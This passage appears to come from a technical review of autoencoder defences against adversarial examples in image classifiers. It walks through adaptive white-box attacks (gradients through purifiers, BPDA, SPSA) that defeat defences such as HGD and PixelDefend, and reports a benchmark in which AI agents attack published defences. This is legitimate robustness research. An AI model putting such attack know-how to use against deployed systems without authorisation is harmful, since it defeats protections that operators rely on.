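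As a detector, the method had an AUC of 0.93 against the CW attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 against SLIDE. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image has a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Vacanti and Van Looveren also ran white-box attacks. CW and SLIDE reduced the accuracy on reconstructed images to almost zero on all three datasets tested. On CIFAR-10 the detector's AUC fell to 0.77 and 0.73, so it still caught many of the attacks. However, these attacks were designed only to change the label of the reconstruction, not to keep the detection score low.

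ResNet-56 misclassified the attacked images much more often after the autoencoder had reconstructed them. Without the autoencoder, it still labelled 90.6% of the CW images correctly. The disagreement between the two predictions raised the detection score, but the system responds to a high score by using the reconstruction's label, which in this case was wrong.

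## The case that a defended classifier is one more classifier to attack

Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder restored most labels when the attack did not account for it and almost none when it did. Researchers who specialise in breaking defences expect this result. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat an autoencoder and the classifier behind it as a single neural network. On this view, the autoencoder adds a few layers, and the defended system $F(AE(x))$ may have adversarial examples of its own. A fixed attack tests the system only against an attacker who does not know about those layers.

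### The gradient through the autoencoder

To attack the defended system, the attacker needs to know how each value of the original image affects the final loss. If $z=AE(x)$ is the purified image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(AE(x)),y\big)=J_{AE}(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L\big(F(z),y\big).$$

The last factor is the ordinary gradient of the protected classifier, taken at the purified image. $J_{AE}(x)$ is the autoencoder's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output value changes when each input value changes. Multiplying by this matrix converts the changes the attacker wants in the purified image into changes in the original. Neural network training software computes this product automatically, so PGD needs no modification.

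Leaving out the Jacobian can make a vulnerable system look safe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classifier's score is $x_1+5x_2$, clean points have $x_2=0$, and the autoencoder returns $(x_1+b\,x_2,\ 0)$. With $b=-8$, the autoencoder still reproduces every clean point perfectly, but the defended system's score becomes $x_1-8x_2$. The table shows two attacks on the clean point (1, 0), each with a budget of 0.3 per coordinate. A negative score means the point is misclassified.

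| Attack computed against | Altered point | Score, classifier alone | Score, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Autoencoder and classifier together | (0.7, 0.3) | 2.2 | −1.7 |

The autoencoder makes the system easier to attack. A positive clean point needs $x_1>1.8$ to be safe without the autoencoder and $x_1>2.7$ with it. An experimenter who only replayed the fixed attack would miss this and report an excellent defence, because that attack fools the undefended classifier but raises the defended system's score from 1 to 3.1.

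With $b=0$ the autoencoder helps even against a white-box attacker, so the one-model argument doesn't prove that every purifier fails. It shows that we can't use a replayed attack to tell the good autoencoder from the bad one, which scores higher here.

### Stacked networks that were easier to fool

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), one of the first tests of an autoencoder defence, found the same effect in real networks. Gu and Rigazio computed adversarial examples for four MNIST classifiers, which misclassified at least 99.6% of them. For each classifier, they then trained an autoencoder to turn these examples back into the original images and to leave clean images unchanged.

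The defence worked very well against replayed examples. Each classifier's error rate fell below 3% when inputs first passed through its own autoencoder, and never exceeded 9.2% even when the autoencoder had trained on examples made for a different classifier.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as one network, searching for the smallest successful perturbation. They measured distortion as the average squared change per pixel.

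| Classifier | Error on replayed examples, with autoencoder | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The attacker needed 41% to 60% less distortion to fool the defended system than to fool the bare classifier. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder, which was trained without knowledge of the classification task, had its own "blind-spots" with respect to that task.

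A denoising autoencoder trained only on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also left the combined network easier to attack, so adversarial training images were not the cause. This autoencoder did cut the error on replayed examples to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

They concluded that designers should train the whole network together, and added a penalty on how strongly each layer's output responds to changes in its input. The penalty raised the distortion needed to fool each of the four classifiers, from 0.084 to 0.107 for the smallest and from 0.095 to 0.106 for the convolutional one. The gain was modest, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

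### Purifiers without a useful gradient

Some purifiers contain a step that stops the gradient from reaching the input, such as rounding each pixel to the nearest of a few grey levels. The rounded value stays constant as the pixel changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule then multiplies the classifier's gradient by a Jacobian of zeros, and PGD has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change to the input might flip the label.

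In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a way round this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier $t$ when computing the system's output, but replaces it with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. A purifier should return nearly the same image that it receives, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which drops out of the chain rule:

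$$\nabla_x L\big(F(t(x)),y\big)\approx \nabla_z L\big(F(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=t(x)}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the approximate gradients are usually good enough. The replacement must resemble the purifier on altered images as well as clean ones. For the autoencoder with $b=-8$, using the identity as the replacement would give the gradient (1, 5) instead of (1, −8), and the attacker would push $x_2$ the wrong way.

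Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on gradients that were missing, random, or too large or small to use. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

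PixelDefend, the purifier that Song and colleagues built from a model of clean images, was among the seven. It adjusts an image in many small steps to make it more probable under that model, and the gradient vanishes when it is backpropagated through those steps. Uesato and colleagues avoided computing the gradient by using SPSA, which estimates the best direction for the attack from the system's outputs for pairs of small random changes to the image. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 75% under a replayed FGSM attack to about 10% under SPSA, no better than guessing among ten classes. They tested their own re-implementation of PixelDefend, so the figure might differ for the original.

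Uesato and colleagues also attacked the same model used as a detector, and the result is stronger evidence against the idea that adversarial images can be detected because they lie off the data surface. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, the detector caught 99.7% of PGD examples computed without taking it into account. They then changed the attack to optimise for both a wrong label and a high probability under the model. The detector caught none of the new examples, and the model rated them as more probable than the clean originals. Ordinary adversarial examples had been improbable only because the attack did not require them to be probable.

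### Robustness and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to the gap between a defence's test score and its real robustness. Let $R(\theta)$ be a model's average loss under the worst perturbations within the budget, and let $\hat R(\theta,f)$ be its average loss under a particular attack $f$. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta,f).$$

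A good test result can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that many exist and $f$ fails to find them. Nobody can calculate $R(\theta)$ exactly for a large network, but an experimenter can still ask whether $f$ would find adversarial examples if there were any. There is little reason to think it would if it computes them on the protected classifier alone, because the defended system may be vulnerable to different inputs even though it shares the classifier's parameters.

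The same reasoning can also support a defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with PGD, and its accuracy was 47% under a gradient-based attack at 8/255. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA, which doesn't rely on the network's own gradients, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. These results therefore gave no sign that adversarial training had made the classifier's weaknesses harder for PGD to find.

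### The rise and fall of a competition winner

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is the best-known autoencoder defence to fail in this way. Liao, Liang and colleagues designed it for ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than the images in most earlier tests (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017).

The first design was a plain convolutional autoencoder, whose bottleneck reduced clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%. A U-Net kept clean accuracy at 75.3%. The U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input instead of reconstructing the whole image.

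Training the U-Net to match clean pixels did not protect the classifier. For perturbations of up to 16/255, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 14%. Liao and colleagues measured how far each layer's output differed from its output on the clean image and found that the small remaining error grew from layer to layer. By the last layer, it was almost as large as it was without the U-Net.

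They therefore moved the comparison from the pixels to the classifier. If $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ of the frozen classifier, $x$ the clean image and $\hat x$ the denoised version of its adversarial counterpart, HGD minimises

$$\lVert f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\rVert_1.$$

One version of HGD uses the last convolutional layer and another uses the raw class scores, and neither needs correct labels. Vacanti and Van Looveren's later method also matches the classifier's outputs, but it trains on clean images, whereas HGD's inputs are adversarial.

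Liao and colleagues made those inputs in advance. They applied seven attacks to each of 30,000 images, using FGSM or iterated FGSM against three undefended networks, separately or together, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The resulting 210,000 images stayed the same throughout training, so the denoiser was never trained on an example computed against itself. The researchers left generating attacks during training for future work.

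In the main tests, the denoiser protected Inception v3, one of the three networks. The attack used Inception v3 without the denoiser for half the test images and Inception v4, which was not used in training, for the other half.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack on v3, 4/255 | Attack on v3, 16/255 | Attack on v4, 4/255 | Attack on v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
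| U-Net matching pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| HGD matching raw scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Adversarially trained v3 | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

HGD did better than an Inception v3 that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples from several networks, and it needed far fewer images and much less training. It then won a defence competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The organisers tested each of 107 teams' defences against 156 submitted attacks. HGD's normalised score was 0.953, and the runner-up's was 0.924.

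The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images. Liao and colleagues inferred that HGD works partly by removing the attacker's perturbation and partly by adding one of its own that makes the image easier for the classifier.

None of these attacks took the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues called the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box" because they generated the examples using the protected classifier, but they acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call them oblivious. The competitors also wrote their attacks without access to the defences.

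Uesato and colleagues repeated the oblivious test on ImageNet at 2/255, and their copy of the defended system scored 75%. When they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together at the same budget, accuracy fell to 0%. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini attacked the code and trained networks that Liao and colleagues had released. Unmodified PGD at 4/255 again reduced accuracy to 0%, and the system assigned the randomly chosen target class to every image.

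The budget in the second attack was a quarter of the one at which HGD had originally scored 69.2%, so a larger budget cannot explain the collapse in accuracy. HGD is a smooth, deterministic network with usable gradients, and the attackers needed neither BPDA nor any other new technique. They only changed the attack to include the denoiser in the gradient calculation.

### What the attacker's ignorance is worth

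Liao and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that white-box attacks "are less likely to happen in practical systems" and that protection against black-box attacks is therefore more desirable. Many real attackers don't have access to the parameters of the system they attack, and some will reuse images that fooled a public classifier.

HGD's results are good evidence of how well it works against such attackers. The 156 competition attacks came from many teams trying to defeat the other teams' defences. Uesato and colleagues, who reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, still cite it as progress against black-box attacks. An operator worried only about ready-made adversarial images could reasonably use it.

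The evidence does not support a broader claim, because oblivious attackers are an unusually weak kind of black-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker to show that some defences fail even against very weak attackers. Athalye and Carlini point out that a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its parameters, and they argue that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

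Secrecy is also hard to keep. Anyone can download the released HGD networks, so an operator who used them unchanged could face a white-box attacker. Even if the parameters stay private, an attacker who can submit images and read the class scores can use a method such as SPSA. Such attacks take far more computation than following a gradient, and a limit on queries could make them impractical. To claim that protection, an operator would have to state the limit and test against an attacker who uses every allowed query.

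### How to design an adaptive test

By 2020 almost everyone who proposed a defence also reported an adaptive attack on it, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost nobody in 2017. Yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences chosen from leading conferences, using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

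They advise starting with ordinary gradient descent on the complete system, including any purifier, and adding complications only if that fails, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed. If a defence has several parts, the attacker should concentrate on one or two whose failure would be enough to defeat it.

The loss function matters most. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can find the highest value and still not fool the system.

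Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often found it effective to alter the input until an inner layer of the network gives nearly the same output for it as for a clean image from another class. A detector that relies on that layer then has little to distinguish the altered image from a clean one.

They also recommend trying several optimisers with enough steps and restarts. Combining a new defence with adversarial training requires a strong adaptive attack during training. Many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the new component weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

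Even a carefully designed attack that fails is weak evidence of robustness, because the defender has to show that no attack would succeed. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that good adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences.

### Can AI agents carry out the attacks?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) turned that statement into a test for AI agents. It includes 51 working implementations of published image defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course by Google. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a set budget. It breaks the defence if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

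Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models in the conference version of the paper, published that July.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Researchers' own code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the state of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations to accept an image and return class probabilities in the required form. It made 22 of them differentiable and successfully attacked 11 with PGD. No model in the first version of the study broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated library, because the agents kept calling functions that the library does not contain.

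These scores predate the models of 2026, and automated attacks have since advanced in a neighbouring field. *Claudini* (2026) describes attacks on language models, devised by AI agents, that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Agents broke MagNet, which Carlini and Wagner had already defeated in 2017. The benchmark's implementation classified 71.1% of unaltered images correctly, and every agent that produced a working attack reduced accuracy to 0.4% or less. Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations are simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails. Published attacks might also have been in the agents' training data, although giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve their results.

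Another autoencoder defence, which masks parts of a learned memory, survived. The best attacks reduced its two implementations only from 93.0% to 88.1% and 92.1%. The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to robustness, so those figures are weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a human expert.

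## The case for training the autoencoder against its attacker

HGD was never trained on attacks computed against itself, and such an attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Li and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder should be trained against such attacks. Their method, AdvAE, recomputes attacks on the whole defended system at every training step and updates only the autoencoder, not the classifier it protects.

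Training the autoencoder against an attacker requires choosing an attack, but it keeps the defence separate from the classifier, which is useful to people who use classifiers they did not build. In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) cite a count of 16,167 machine-learning projects on GitHub in 2016, of which 2,200 reused one of five popular image classifiers. Their method, AAA, follows the same plan as AdvAE and trains one autoencoder for several classifiers.

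### The objective and the training loop

Let $\phi$ be the autoencoder's parameters and $\theta$ the classifier's, and let $M_\phi$ be the defended system, which runs the autoencoder and then the classifier. AdvAE solves

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[A_\phi(x,y)+\lambda R_\phi(x)\big],\qquad A_\phi(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(M_\phi(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Minimising the first term, $A_\phi$, is ordinary adversarial training with two changes. The perturbed image passes through the autoencoder before it reaches the classifier, and the minimisation adjusts $\phi$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. The second term, $R_\phi$, is the reconstruction error on the clean image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues measured this error with cross-entropy and added the term because training on the attack alone can lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed high without the term,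 so they set $\lambda$ to 0 and never trained the MNIST autoencoder to reproduce its input. On CIFAR-10, they set $\lambda$ to 1.

The training loop runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier on clean images and freeze its parameters.
2. Draw a batch of clean training images with their correct labels.
3. Run PGD on each image, computing the gradient through the current autoencoder and the classifier together.
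4. Pass the altered images through both networks and calculate the classification loss. If $\lambda$ is above zero, also pass the clean images through the autoencoder and add $\lambda$ times their reconstruction error.
5. Calculate the gradient of this total with respect to the autoencoder's parameters, and update those parameters alone.
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch, and stop when the loss on held-out images no longer improves.

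For CIFAR-10, the attack in step 3 takes 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Training typically needed 30 to 50 passes through the data.

The classifier's parameters stay fixed, but the gradients in steps 3 and 5 both pass through its layers, so the defender needs white-box access to the classifier during training. Someone who can only submit images and read the labels cannot run this loop.

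### Why the attacks have to keep up with the autoencoder

In the two-dimensional example, the classifier's score is $x_1+5x_2$, and the autoencoder returns $(x_1+b\,x_2,\ 0)$. An attack on the classifier alone moves the clean point (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.3), and the defended system gives this fixed example a score of $0.7-0.3b$. An attacker who recomputes the perturbation for the current $b$ can push the score down to $0.7-0.3|b|$. Compared with $b=0$, a negative $b$ therefore raises the score on the fixed example but lets the recomputed attack push the score lower.

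| $b$ | Score on the fixed example | Score under a recomputed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| −8 | 3.1 | −1.7 |

If training uses only the fixed example and rewards a higher score for the correct class, $b$ becomes more and more negative. The training loss keeps falling while the system becomes easier to attack. Training to restore the clean pixels, as Gu and Rigazio did, stops at $b=-1$, where the autoencoder returns the fixed example exactly to (1, 0). Even there, the system is weaker against a new attack than it is at $b=0$.

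When the adversarial examples are recomputed, the attacker reverses the change in $x_2$ as soon as $b$ turns negative, and the next update pushes $b$ back towards zero. Training therefore settles on the projection that the surface argument supports.

*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in real networks, where adding a purifier can reduce white-box robustness. The researchers traced this partly to training examples that are static and independent of the purifier. Computing the examples against the full model helped but did not completely solve the problem. Their second explanation is that purifier training had neglected the combined model's risk under attack. The first term of AdvAE's objective is the combined model's loss under attack, so the objective includes that risk directly.

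### AdvAE on the classifier it trained with

Li and colleagues tested AdvAE with white-box PGD on 1,000 images from each dataset, using the same attack settings as in training. For comparison, they also attacked HGD, Defense-GAN and an adversarially trained classifier with no autoencoder. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest match it can find among the outputs of a network that generates images like the clean training data. This search blocks the gradient, so they attacked Defense-GAN with BPDA.

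| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 1.6% | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2% | 44.0% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvAE | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

On MNIST, AdvAE comes within 2.4 points of adversarial training without changing the classifier. HGD also puts a trained denoiser in front of a frozen classifier, but it did no better than no defence. The two methods differ in both loss function and training examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of recomputing the attack. AdvAE's result still shows that an autoencoder can protect a classifier from a white-box attacker, which earlier failures had left in doubt.

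The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker, since AdvAE misclassifies more than a third of the unaltered photographs. Judging by the clean and robust accuracies, PGD succeeded on about 31% of the images that AdvAE had classified correctly, and on about 32% of those that the adversarially trained classifier had classified correctly. AdvAE's lower robust accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from its extra mistakes on clean images.

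Each figure comes from one training run. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone is about three points either way, so the 4.6-point gap under PGD is only a rough estimate.

Li and colleagues also replayed PGD examples computed against the classifier alone, and AdvAE then scored 62.8% on CIFAR-10. These replayed examples lowered the system's accuracy by less than one point, while the white-box attack lowered it by 20. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is thus large even for a defence trained on adaptive ones.

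### One autoencoder for three classifiers

AAA extends the loop to several frozen classifiers. At intervals during training, the program picks one at random, computes attacks through the autoencoder and that classifier, and updates the autoencoder to resist them. Vaishnavi and colleagues used three classifiers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, chosen for their different architectures. They trained with the same attacks as AdvAE but used a stronger test. PGD took 20 steps from each of 10 random starting points on CIFAR-10, and 100 steps from each of 50 on MNIST.

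| Protected classifier | Adversarial training, clean | AAA, clean | Adversarial training, PGD | AAA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network from Mądry's group | 99.10% | 99.10% | 88.81% | 90.29% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.37% | 99.19% | 87.67% | 90.12% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 93.32% | 99.17% | 71.76% | 89.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet from Mądry's group | 81.49% | 80.06% | 45.89% | 45.34% |
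| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 71.95% | 78.22% | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| CIFAR-10, network with four convolutional layers | 69.48% | 79.60% | 36.40% | 45.16% |

The strongest CIFAR-10 classifier does slightly better with ordinary adversarial training than with the shared autoencoder. The autoencoder raises the weakest classifier's accuracy by about 10 points on clean images and 9 points under attack. In the ResNet row, Vaishnavi and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier is about 10 points more accurate on clean images than Li and colleagues' comparison classifier, which suggests that Li's classifier was poorly tuned.

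AAA's scores are nearly the same for all three classifiers in each group, regardless of the classifier's own ability. One likely reason is that the autoencoder does part of the recognition. The U-Net in front of the four-layer network adds many layers, so the defended system is a much larger model than the network that underwent adversarial training by itself. The fully connected MNIST classifier correctly classified 98.00% of clean images without any defence and 99.17% with the autoencoder. Clean images contain no perturbations to remove, so this improvement suggests that the autoencoder also helps with recognition.

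The autoencoder's output supports the same conclusion. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on classification loss alone, people could not recognise the digits in its MNIST reconstructions, although the classifiers could. The researchers suspect that the outputs are abstract features suited to those classifiers.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen if the autoencoder can also keep a share $c$ of the second coordinate, so that it returns $(x_1+b\,x_2,\ c\,x_2)$. The defended system's score is then $x_1+(b+5c)\,x_2$, and an attacker gains nothing by changing $x_2$ when $b=-5c$. Both $b=c=0$ and $b=-5$, $c=1$ satisfy this condition. For the altered point (0.7, −0.3), the first choice returns (0.7, 0) and the second returns (2.2, −0.3), which is much farther from the clean point (1, 0). The classifier's score is 0.7 in both cases, so the classification loss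 is the same.

AdvAE's reconstruction term cannot separate them either, because both choices reproduce every clean point perfectly. AAA has a different term. For a batch of $m$ clean images $x^{(i)}$ and their adversarial versions $\tilde x^{(i)}$, it adds

$$\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(AE_\phi(\tilde x^{(i)})-x^{(i)}\big)^2$$

to the classification loss. This compares the reconstruction of the altered image with the clean original. In the example, the squared error is 0.09 for the first choice and 1.53 for the second.

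Vaishnavi and colleagues tested each loss separately on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used a budget of 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST and trained all the autoencoders on recomputed adversarial examples.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 99.10% | 88.81% | 87.73% | 62.16% |
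| Autoencoder, classification loss | 99.08% | 90.44% | 87.59% | 68.29% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction loss | 99.17% | 89.20% | 89.26% | 21.87% |
| Autoencoder, both losses | 99.15% | 91.13% | 87.40% | 63.98% |

On Fashion-MNIST, recomputing the attack helps little if the autoencoder learns only to restore pixels. HGD's designers had found the same on ImageNet with fixed adversarial examples. Adding the reconstruction term to the classification loss lowers accuracy under PGD by about four points on Fashion-MNIST. Vaishnavi and colleagues accepted the drop because they wanted the autoencoder to work with other classifiers too.

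They also tried two attacks designed around the autoencoder, and neither broke the defence. One added the reconstruction error to PGD's loss, and the other altered an image until its internal code resembled that of an image from another class. These checks are useful, but the defence's own designers ran them, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated many defences that had passed such tests.

### Training the classifier behind a frozen autoencoder

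Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, a different team from AdvAE's, reverse the roles. They train the autoencoder on clean images, freeze it, and then train the classifier adversarially behind it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(F_\theta(AE(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here the classifier's parameters $\theta$ change while the autoencoder stays fixed. The autoencoder is meant to move altered images back towards the surface of clean data, which would make the classifier's task easier. This arrangement cannot protect a finished classifier without retraining it.

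Li, Yin and colleagues apply the same idea to adversarial distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a larger, robust "teacher". In AdaAD, one version of this method, the attack searches for the perturbation that makes the two networks' outputs differ most, and the student is then trained to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image. Li, Yin and colleagues put the frozen autoencoder in front of both networks during the attack and the training. Their teacher was already adversarially trained behind the autoencoder.

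The tests used FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two self-adjusting versions of PGD, one untargeted and one targeted; FAB, which looks for small perturbations that cross a class boundary; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Researchers like AutoAttack because its settings are fixed, so a poorly chosen step size cannot make a defence look stronger than it is.

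The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, at 8/255. Ordinary distillation trains the student without adversarial examples.

| Training | Autoencoder | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| AdaAD | No | 85.45% | 61.03% | 56.50% | 51.15% |
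| AdaAD | Yes | 85.27% | 82.45% | 85.06% | 85.15% |
| Ordinary distillation | No | 87.82% | 41.24% | 9.39% | 1.86% |
| Ordinary distillation | Yes | 88.46% | 64.52% | 68.10% | 77.74% |

These figures measure robustness against an attacker who does not know about the autoencoder, so they are not white-box results, even though the attack used in training passed through the autoencoder. Li, Yin and colleagues write that it "must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who found it could target both networks together and greatly weaken the defence.

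The order of the scores is also evidence of this. Without the autoencoder, AutoAttack does the most damage, followed by PGD and then FGSM, as expected. With the autoencoder, the order is reversed. After ordinary distillation, accuracy is 64.52% under single-step FGSM and 77.74% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, which is itself stronger than FGSM.

Another test in the same paper used adversarial examples made with two other networks, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16. Transferred CW examples barely affected the adversarially trained system with the autoencoder, which still scored about 82%. It scored between 61% and 67% on the transferred PGD and AutoAttack examples, compared with 82% under the same two attacks in the main tests. An attacker with access to the classifier should do better than one who has to use a substitute. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes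 an automated tool for robustness testing, screens models using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. The ResNet-34 examples exceed that threshold, with differences of 0.21 under PGD and 0.18 under AutoAttack, and the black-box attack is stronger in both cases.

These transferred attacks are probably the best available guide to how much the autoencoder helps. After the standard 110 passes through the training data, the autoencoder changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.0 points, and after 200 passes it added between 0.3 and 5.2. Gains of that size are more believable than 34 points, because the CIFAR-10 autoencoder has only three convolutional layers with three channels each, or about 250 parameters, and can't have learned much about what photographs look like. Running AutoAttack through both networks would show how much of the improvement is real,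 and a result near the ordinary 48% seems more likely than one near 82%.

### Adversarially trained classifiers today

AdvAE and AAA predate AutoAttack, which came out in 2020. Their published scores were measured mainly against PGD, with FGSM and CW as additional attacks. When Li, Yin and colleagues tested ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy was about four to five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar gap would reduce AAA's 45% on CIFAR-10 to about 40%, but that is only a guess, because an autoencoder can distort gradients in ways that a plain classifier does not.

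RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the ranking's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. The best model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built it in *MeanSparse* by taking an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and adding a step that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages.

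Much of the recent progress came from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack by training on 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how much computation is used. They estimate that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like their original class.

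A ResNet-18 is a fairer comparison for the autoencoders of 2019. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one trained with a fast form of adversarial training scored 50.45% under AutoAttack. The autoencoders are somewhat behind this small modern classifier and about 30 points behind the record. Part of the gap to the record is due to age, since AdvAE and AAA had none of the artificial data or larger networks that raised the record. Both might also help an adversarially trained autoencoder.

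### Training cost and clean accuracy

Moving adversarial training into the autoencoder does not reduce the compute needed for the training itself. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. With an autoencoder, every step of the attack also has to pass through a second network.

Suppose a pass through the classifier costs $C_F$ and a pass through the autoencoder costs $C_A$. Training $N$ similar classifiers separately costs in proportion to $N C_F$, and training one shared autoencoder costs in proportion to $C_F+C_A$, if both need the same number of steps. The autoencoder is cheaper when

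$$N > 1+\frac{C_A}{C_F}.$$

If the two networks require equal computation, the autoencoder reduces the computation needed for training only when the owner has at least three classifiers. It also adds a pass for every image the system classifies afterwards. On these figures, ordinary adversarial training is the better choice for a single classifier that the owner can retrain, and it is also more accurate in Li and colleagues' tests.

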